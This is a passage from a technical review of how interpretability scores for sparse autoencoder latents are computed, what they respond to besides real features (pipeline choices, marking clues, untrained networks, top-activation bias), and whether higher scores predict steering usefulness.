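Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that don't ask the judge a question at all. Surprisal scoring is based on how well a language model predicts the text of a passage. If an explanation is good, it should make active passages easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, the value of the explanation is

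$$I(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative text "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a random active passage has a higher value of $I$ than a random inactive one. An explanation can raise this score by conveying the topic of a passage without saying which tokens matter.

Embedding scoring uses the explanation like a search query. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how closely the passage matches. The score is again the AUC. This method favours explanations about subject matter and does badly with ones about grammar. For example, one latent was active on words like "plus", and its explanation described logical operators and conjunctions. With this explanation, the judge found "plus" in a sentence about installation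 costs, and the simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, because the sentence is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement by having people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages. The four-point scale ran from an unrelated explanation to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The table gives each score's rank correlation with these ratings and the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each. The costs in the first three rows are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

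| Score | What the judge or scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts a value for every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Says whether a passage activates the latent | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens fit | 0.69 | $676 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage with and without the explanation | 0.34 | no estimate |
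| Embedding | Measures similarity between passage and explanation | 0.32 | about $50 |

Fuzzing matched the human ratings best and cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. It may have beaten detection partly because the top human rating was for explaining the active tokens, which is also what fuzzing tests. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since an explanation that scores well on fuzzing but badly on detection probably leaves out the context.

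These scores all test explanations of what activates a latent, but Paulo and colleagues also devised one for explanations of its effects. They generate text with and without an intervention on the latent, and measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation after the altered text than after the unaltered text. A strong enough intervention could make the network repeat a single word, which would be easy to explain, so they compare only interventions that change the network's predictions by the same amount. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes words about reputation more likely, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Within the same layer, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some latents that look uninterpretable on the usual tests may therefore be explainable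 by their effects.

### The SAEBench score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests for comparing autoencoders and applied them to more than 200. Their interpretability test is a form of detection, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 1,000 latents sampled from each autoencoder. The judge sees 14 passages, or windows, for each latent:

- 10 random windows,
- 2 with the latent's strongest activations, and
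- 2 sampled with a probability proportional to the strength of the activation.

The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly, averaged over the latents.

Suppose we test a latent for Wednesday. The two windows with the strongest activations contain the word "Wednesday", and the other two active windows contain "Wed" and "midweek". The latent is inactive in all 10 random windows, as is likely for a latent that rarely activates. A judge that ignores the explanation and always answers "inactive" correctly labels 10 of the 14 windows and scores 0.71.

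Given the explanation "the word Wednesday", the judge might find the two strongest of the four active windows and miss the other two, so it gets 12 right and scores 0.86. Given "dates and days", it might find all four but also pick two random windows that contain other dates, which again gives 12 right and a score of 0.86. Given "anything to do with time", it might find all four but wrongly pick four random windows, which gives a score of 0.71, the same as for a judge that picks no windows.

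Two other measures distinguish these cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of active windows that the judge gets right and the share of inactive windows that it gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the judge's precision, which is the share of the windows it picks that are active, and its recall, which is the share of the active windows that it picks. It can be written as

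$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of active windows that the judge picks, $FP$ the number of inactive windows it picks, and $FN$ the number of active windows it misses.

| Judge's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks no windows | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks every window | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Picks 2 active windows ("the word Wednesday") | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
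| Picks 4 active and 2 inactive ("dates and days") | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Picks 4 active and 4 inactive ("anything to do with time") | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret than F1, because a judge that gives every window the same answer scores 0.5 whichever answer it gives. F1 gives no credit for recognising inactive windows, so a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 0, while one that always answers "active" scores 0.44. "Dates and days" scores higher than "the word Wednesday" on both measures, but the two have the same accuracy.

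A judge can score 0.71 with no information, but if it picked four windows at random, it would score only 0.59 on average. Scores on this test should therefore be read differently from the detection scores of Paulo and colleagues, who used equal numbers of active and inactive passages. A score of 0.75 on their test is halfway between chance and a perfect score. On the *SAEBench* test, it is barely above 0.71, and the halfway point between 0.71 and a perfect score is 0.86.

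The floor depends on how often a latent is active, so it can bias comparisons between autoencoders as well as make the differences look small. If the Wednesday latent were active in three of the random windows, a judge that always answered "inactive" would get only 7 of 14 right. Unless the random windows are chosen to be inactive, a cautious judge will therefore give rare latents a small advantage. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose as autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Larger autoencoders tend to have rarer latents, so the floor could account for part of this rise, although better latents could too.

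None of these measures can detect a bad explanation if the random windows contain no text that contradicts it. For example, a latent might respond only to "Wednesday". Ten windows of web text might well mention no other day, and the explanation "days of the week" would then get a perfect score on every measure. Still, in earlier tests, Karvonen and colleagues found that the score rose steadily on average as they trained their autoencoders.

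### Explainers that test their own hypotheses

An explainer that is given only passages where the latent is active has the same difficulty as the judge in this example, because it cannot find out that "Tuesday" would leave the latent inactive. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *SAGE* by letting the explainer run experiments.

Their system starts with the 10 passages that activate a latent most and writes four possible explanations. To test each one, it generates new text that should activate the latent if the explanation is right, runs the text through the network and measures the latent's activation. It accepts the explanation if the activation is as strong as predicted, revises it if it is partly right, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If a result contradicts the explanation, the system can also keep the explanation for now and try a different text, in case the first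 was a poor test. Testing ends when the system has accepted or rejected every explanation or run out of turns. It then combines the accepted explanations into a final one, which may list several meanings.

The experiments help the system rule out explanations that are too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents with automated explanations, described one latent in the model Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", found the latent inactive, and limited its final explanation to "can't". For a latent in Gemma 2 2B related to locks in computer code, the system tried "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activation, so it could exclude the everyday sense of "lock".

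Han and colleagues compared their explanations with those from Neuronpedia's method on 10 latents from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods. Generative accuracy tests whether new text written from an explanation activates the latent, and predictive accuracy tests whether the explanation predicts the latent's activity on unseen text. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for theirs, and predictive accuracy was 0.64 and 0.71.

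The larger gain, in generative accuracy, is less surprising because the system keeps an explanation when text written from it activates the latent, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures. Generative accuracy also favours narrow explanations. The explanation "can't" will produce activating text every time, even if the latent also responds to other words. The gain in predictive accuracy is a better sign that the explanations improved, but it is modest, and one layer showed no gain. With 10 latents per layer, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The comparison does show how much a score can depend on the explainer, since the latents were the same in both cases.

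### Tests without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove this dependence by leaving out the explanation. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, whether or not anyone can describe the difference. Their intruder test adapts one that Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a list.

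In each trial, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder so that the marks don't reveal which passage it is. All four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. The score is the share of trials in which the judge finds the intruder, and random guessing would score 20% on average.

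Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the active passages came from the strongest tenth. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same latents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The correlation for fuzzing was lower, at 0.69, but the human raters in that comparison had a different task from the judge. Claude's scores were mostly lower than the human ones, so they do not seem to depend on patterns that people can't see. Paulo and Belrose had designed the test, so other raters might do less well.

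A latent with a high intruder score may still have more than one meaning. If a latent activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles, a judge might see two passages about each and still pick out a fifth about cooking. The test also doesn't check whether the latent is active everywhere it should be, because the judge never sees text that fits the pattern but leaves the latent inactive.

The intruder test still needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also developed a version that uses embeddings and needs less compute. It measures whether a new active passage is closer in meaning to other active passages than to inactive ones, and whether a new inactive passage is closer to the inactive ones. Existing embedding models did this poorly, perhaps because they could not make use of the marks around active tokens. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained one further on another model's latents,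 using about 300 that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Explanations still influence this version indirectly, since the embedding model was trained on latents that were easy to explain.

In a final variation, all five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different part of its activation range. If a latent measured the intensity of something, a judge should be able to pick out a weak example among strong ones, and vice versa. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest examples among the strongest 51% of the time, but found the strongest among the weakest only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because a strongly activating passage is usually the clearest example of what the latent responds to and so the least likely to look out of place. Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence of latents that work as a scale of intensity, although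 a better judge might have detected differences that Llama missed.

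## What the scores respond to besides the feature

A latent's interpretability score can also depend on the text, the passages, the explainer, the judge and the network that researchers choose. They usually take a high score to mean that the latent is understandable, but it is poor evidence of that if the score would have been just as high with an irrelevant explanation or an untrained network. Several recent studies have checked this by changing one of these choices at a time.

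### Choices in the pipeline

To see how much these choices matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents repeatedly under different conditions. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 latents per experiment. They varied

- the corpus (two collections of general text called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, or computer code),
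- the draw, meaning which 10 of a latent's 100 most strongly activating passages they used,
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases).

For comparison, they scored three types of autoencoder: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The judge was always Gemini Flash. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which is high if the passages that most activate a latent are the ones that fit its explanation. The table gives the percentage of the variance in scores they attribute to each factor.

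| Model | Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

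The type of autoencoder accounts for at most 3% in seven of the eight rows. The exception is detection on Apertus, at 15%, although the paper's main text gives 11%. Each row adds up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between latents, so the percentages seem to cover only the variance due to these five factors. They also depend on how different the conditions were. Switching from Wikipedia to code is a large change, while the three autoencoders may have been about equally interpretable.

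Individual latents did not keep their scores, which is a stronger result. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the conditions change, and around 0 if two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for different latents. They call anything below 0.5 poor. On Pythia, changing the draw gave −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. Simulation and detection scores were much more stable when the explanation was paraphrased (0.86 and 0.82), but the correlation for fuzzing was only 0.24, so fuzzing scores apparently depend on how an explanation is phrased as well as what it means.

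For one latent, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages rather than the explanations. The noise matters most to researchers who use scores to choose individual latents for closer study. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

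Some of this instability may be specific to the study. Its detection test used 10 active and 10 inactive passages per latent, so a single changed answer moved the score by 0.05. In the experiment on draws, the standard deviation of detection scores across Pythia latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, so one answer could move a latent past many others. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per latent, which should give steadier scores. The average simulation score on Pythia also varied, from 0.52 in one draw to −0.12 in another. With more than 200 latents, independent chance differences should mostly cancel in the average, so something that affected all the latents probably changed between draws.

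The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than expected by chance. Some score differences between corpora are legitimate, since a latent that responds to computer code may have nothing to respond to on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both largely general web text, so differences in content don't easily explain this result.

Comparing scores from two papers with different pipelines is therefore risky. Comparing autoencoders within one pipeline is safer, but the result may still depend on the test. On Pythia, for example, the Matryoshka autoencoder scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than the standard one on simulation, but almost exactly the same on fuzzing.

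### Clues in the test passages

Even with a fixed pipeline, a judge might get the right answers without using the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for clues that would allow this in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, where the judge sees passages with marked tokens. Chen randomly sampled 500 latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, which together had 1,001 stored tests.

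The software makes each active passage by cutting a window of 17 tokens around the token where the latent is most active. In 91% of these passages, that token is the ninth, in the centre. The software marks the most active tokens, so the centre nearly always has a mark. Inactive passages have no active tokens, so the software chooses which positions to mark with a random number generator. But it resets the generator to the same starting point each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

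A simple rule can therefore pass the test by answering "yes" if the centre token has a mark and "no" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy is 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges. A rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969, because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and inferred which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive passages were really in random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on their positions, so its score would not change.

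Chen also proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of marks in active passages and $P_-$ the distribution in inactive ones. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. If the software marked inactive passages the same way as active ones, the distance would be 0 and no rule of this kind could do better than guessing. Chen proposed copying the marks from random active passages onto inactive ones, but did not build or test a set of passages marked this way.

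There is little sign that the judges used the centre clue, and they had no feedback to learn it from. For each of three judges, Chen found 16 passages where the clue pointed to the wrong answer. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages with no mark in the centre, and rejected all 5 inactive ones with a mark there. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Judges did somewhat better on latents where the number was a good guide, but these latents may just have had sharper activations that were easier to explain. The stored scores may therefore be sound, but a score of 0.838 doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good, because a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher.

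Tests made with other software contain different clues. Newer tests on Neuronpedia use 127-token windows that aren't centred on the strongest activation, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But inactive passages still have more marks, and the rule that counts them scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the judges (in just 27 tests of 12 latents). The current version of delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, always marks one particular position in inactive passages. Chen also found that the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages delphi produced for each latent. *SAEBench* doesn't mark tokens, so its test has no clue of this kind.

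### Windows cut at random offsets

To remove the position clue, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 of the latents. For each latent, five windows contained an activation at a random position and five were random text. Chen used simulation for this test instead of fuzzing.

On the original windows, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of about 0.73 with the true values. On the new windows it gives 0.003. Predicting 1 at the best single position instead, which Chen chose after seeing the results, gives only 0.015.

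The judges' scores fell too, but stayed well above these levels. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers instead of writing text, scored 0.478 on the original windows and 0.331 on the new ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386 on the original windows, much lower than the centre rule, and 0.194 on the new ones. When Chen gave the judges explanations that belonged to other latents, Jev scored only 0.013 and Llama 0.019 on the new windows, so both models must have been using the explanations.

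The missing clue may not explain all of the fall in Jev's score, because the new windows were also longer and included a larger share of inactive text. The order of the latents changed less than the scores did. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.9 for scores from two halves of the same set. Chen's pre-planned test did not find that the clue distorts the ranking of latents, but with 49 latents and one judge, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

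The risk is greater for a judge trained on passages of this kind, since it can learn the clue. Chen trained a small model on the original windows with explanations, and it scored 0.526 on latents held out of training. A second model, given no explanations, still scored 0.438. On the new windows, the first model's score fell to 0.193.

### Untrained networks

A judge may use a correct explanation, and the latent may still reflect nothing that the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on networks with random weights. (The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

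They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same models before training and with two scrambled versions, in which they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Only one scrambled version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. As a control, they also fed the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

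They then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Random networks may do so well because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

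$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder could still recover them. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure despite these steps and may even add to it. They could not tell which effect matters more.

Their examples suggest that this structure is the identity of individual words. In a scrambled version of the largest model, one latent's strongest activations were all on the word "tasks", and another's were all on "small". The explanation for the first was about tasks, responsibilities and jobs. A judge can easily predict where such a latent is active, even though the network has done little more than pass on which word it received.

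Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token and higher for one that is active on many. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the largest model, only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores. The average score did not show this difference, because simple latents can score as well as abstract ones.

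According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the result valid but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. A word like "tasks" is already a sparse and meaningful unit of the input, but a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, may not be.

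Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. A latent for the word "tasks" is understandable, so in a sense its high score is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the network had learned something about tasks.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues showed on synthetic data that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while recovering features poorly. They also trained three autoencoders with some parts kept random or nearly so, using real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. One kept its decoder directions at their random starting values. Another, called Soft-Frozen, could change each decoder direction only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The third kept its encoder directions random and learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

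Korznikov and colleagues explained 200 latents from each autoencoder, using up to 15 of the most strongly activating passages per latent, then tested the explanations on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not. The average score was 0.90 for the ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen version (0.87 in the paper's abstract), each from a single run. The Soft-Frozen version also performed about as well as ordinary autoencoders at predicting labelled concepts from individual latents (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that such scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

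But the Soft-Frozen version is far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

A direction in the restricted decoder can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn without restriction. Since the judge is asked only about activity and never sees the decoder direction, restricting the decoder need not affect the score much.

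The version with a random encoder is a better control for this kind of score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still enough to make a few convincing examples weak evidence for an autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues found latents in the restricted versions with explanations such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", although they took these examples from the best-scoring latents. The versions also differed in reconstruction. For JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.85 for the ordinary autoencoder, 0.79 for Soft-Frozen, 0.60 with a random encoder and 0.58 with a random decoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

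### Looking only at the strongest activations

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages. In 200 of them the subject is weddings, and the latent's value is between 5 and 10. The other 800 are about football, taxes and many other things, and the value is below 5. An explainer that sees only the ten strongest passages will write "weddings". A judge then applies this explanation perfectly, answering "yes" to every passage about weddings and "no" to everything else. If none of the inactive passages are about weddings, the score depends entirely on how we choose the active ones:

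| Active passages in the test | Share about weddings | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest ones | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers with values above and below 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| A random sample of all 1,000 | 20% | 0.60 |

Every row uses the same latent and the same explanation. Testing on the passages that activate the latent most strongly makes it seem to have one clear meaning, but four fifths of all the passages that activate it have nothing to do with weddings.

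Latents like this can arise when a direction is slightly wrong, as it may have been for the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues. For example, a direction might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the feature for weddings and 0.3 with several others. If all these features occur with similar strength, the wedding passages will produce values about three times as high as the others and fill the top of the list. A random direction can look meaningful for the same reason, because it will happen to lie closer to one feature than to the rest. But this can't fully explain the results of Korznikov and colleagues, since their test passages covered a range of activation strengths. The detection test of van der Ben and colleagues used only the ten passages with the strongest activations, so it would have missed the problem.

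The passages that activate a latent most strongly also depend on the corpus. As Chen notes, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that explanations depend on the data used to find the top activations. A small corpus may not contain the text that a latent responds to most. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile. Of the 258 Pythia latents active anywhere in that sample, only 143 were active in at least ten passages.

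Researchers may still care most about strong activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. But then "weddings" explains only what the latent's high values mean, and researchers should report that the score applies only to those values.

### Controls for a credible score

The easiest control is to shuffle the explanations, so that the judge gets the same passages with an explanation written for another latent. If the score stays well above chance, the judge must be using something other than the explanation. This control reveals only the clues that a particular judge uses, so Chen recommends also reporting the best score that a rule can get without the explanation or the text. Neither check would flag the latents in Heap and colleagues' random networks, because "tasks" is the correct explanation for a latent that responds to "tasks".

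The test passages should be natural windows that begin at random offsets, and together they should cover the latent's full range of activation. The explainer should not have seen any of them. In fuzzing, the marks in inactive passages should match those in active ones in number and position. Researchers who cut their own windows must also recompute the activations correctly. When Chen recomputed them without the special token that marks the start of a text, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was only 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

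Random baselines show how much of a score depends on learning. Running the same pipeline on an untrained network shows what the text and the network's architecture can produce by themselves, and using an autoencoder with a random encoder shows how well arbitrary directions score. The difference between these scores and the ordinary one is more informative than the ordinary score alone. Researchers should also report a measure such as token entropy, because an average can hide the difference between latents for single words and latents for abstract concepts.

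Any comparison between autoencoders needs a fixed pipeline and several random draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the best latents in different draws is less than twice what chance would predict. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of passages and how they chose them, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their list leaves out the judge, which they kept the same throughout, but others would need to know it to reproduce a score.

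## Whether a higher score marks a more useful autoencoder

Even if the score has passed all of these checks, whether the higher-scoring autoencoder is better depends on what we want it for.

On one view, sparse autoencoders are meant to be understood, so a higher score is an improvement in itself. Zhang and Wang describe automated scoring as a direct measure of what sparse autoencoders were meant to achieve, a single meaning for each unit. Someone who reads a list of active latents to see how a model represents a passage needs those latents to make sense.

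On the other view, understanding is a means to something else, such as finding the cause of a behaviour or changing it. The score is then a proxy, worth using only if it predicts success at those tasks. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate autoencoders on properties that practitioners care about. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), the field counts an interpretation as faithful if experiments that change the model confirm a causal link to its behaviour, and steering with latents does not yet meet the standard needed for debugging. Some researchers do not use explanations to choose latents. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) defends choosing them by their statistical link to a behaviour, because short passages of activating text often fail to show what a latent does. *SAEScientist-Bench*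 (2026), a test of AI agents that do interpretability research, separately scores how strongly a latent responds to a concept, how selectively it responds, and how well it steers.

### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether the score predicts success at steering. To steer with a latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model wrote an answer. If the latent stands for cake and a user asks about the model's favourite food, the steered model should say that it likes cake. Following a benchmark called AxBench, a language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

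$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

It is 0 if any of the ratings is 0, so a latent that makes the model repeat "cake" endlessly gets no credit.

They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Each set of 30 covered five designs at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token. An autoencoder's interpretability score was its average on the *SAEBench* test. Its steering score came from 100 of its latents. To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of autoencoders and asks whether the same one is ahead on both measures. Leaving ties aside,

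$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was positive within each of the three models, at 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so differences between the models don't fully explain it. It was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for 50 active latents, then fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Only the figure for 50 was clearly different from zero. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at between 20 and 200 active latents, so the score may be a better guide in the range people normally use than the overall figure suggests.

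On the other hand, the explanations may account for part of the relationship. The judge looks for the concept named in a latent's explanation, so a bad explanation could lower both scores even if the latent has a clear effect. Steering also rarely worked. Each model's average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, more than four in five of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three ratings.

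Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents chosen for having one. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the most likely token, before and after amplification. They ranked the latents by the size of this change in either direction, tried groups from the ranking, and kept the group that steered best. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. The reported 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection method seems to be the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Dividing the new method's average score by the earlier method's gives improvements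 of 41%, 37% and 13%.

After selection, $\tau$ fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the latents that steer best, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental". Their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion, that an autoencoder's average interpretability score does not predict how well its best steering latents work. The steering score covered only the selected latents, but the interpretability score was still the autoencoder's overall average, so the result doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within an autoencoder steer better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing an autoencoder for steering should still test steering directly, because the average score helps little once they can select latents by their effects.

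### Why activity is a poor guide to effects

A likely reason for the weak link is that interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, while steering depends on the effect of changing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined a similar gap in the scores researchers use to find latents involved in a behaviour, such as the correlation between a latent's activity and the model's output.

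In a simple example from Guo and colleagues' paper, an activation has two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. The same problem can arise whenever an intervention changes the activation in a direction in which it doesn't normally vary. Two models could respond identically to every natural activation but in opposite ways to that intervention. Guo and colleagues prove that in this situation, without further assumptions about the model, no score calculated from natural activations and outputs can determine the size or sign of the intervention's effect. They did not test interpretability scores, but the same argument should apply, since the two models would also produce the same interpretability scores.

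The missing information is in the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each number of the activation. If an intervention adds $\Delta(H)$ to the activation $H$, and $F$ is the output, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a linear probe, a simple regression of the output on a latent's activity. They used four language models, each with one autoencoder, and tasks such as recalling capital cities and adding numbers. They set single latents to zero, and in the cases where this had any effect, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time. The probe did so 17% to 35% of the time. It did worse than a coin flip partly because it often predicted no change, which they counted as wrong. It made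 those predictions because it used a latent's activity only at the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones.

Gemma 2 9B, for example, assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the latent that one discovery method ranked first to zero barely changed this probability, while doing the same to the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results. A discovery score identifies an association between a latent's activity and a behaviour. This helps to find candidates, but a claim about a latent's effect needs a gradient or an intervention.

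### Can the score tell designs apart?

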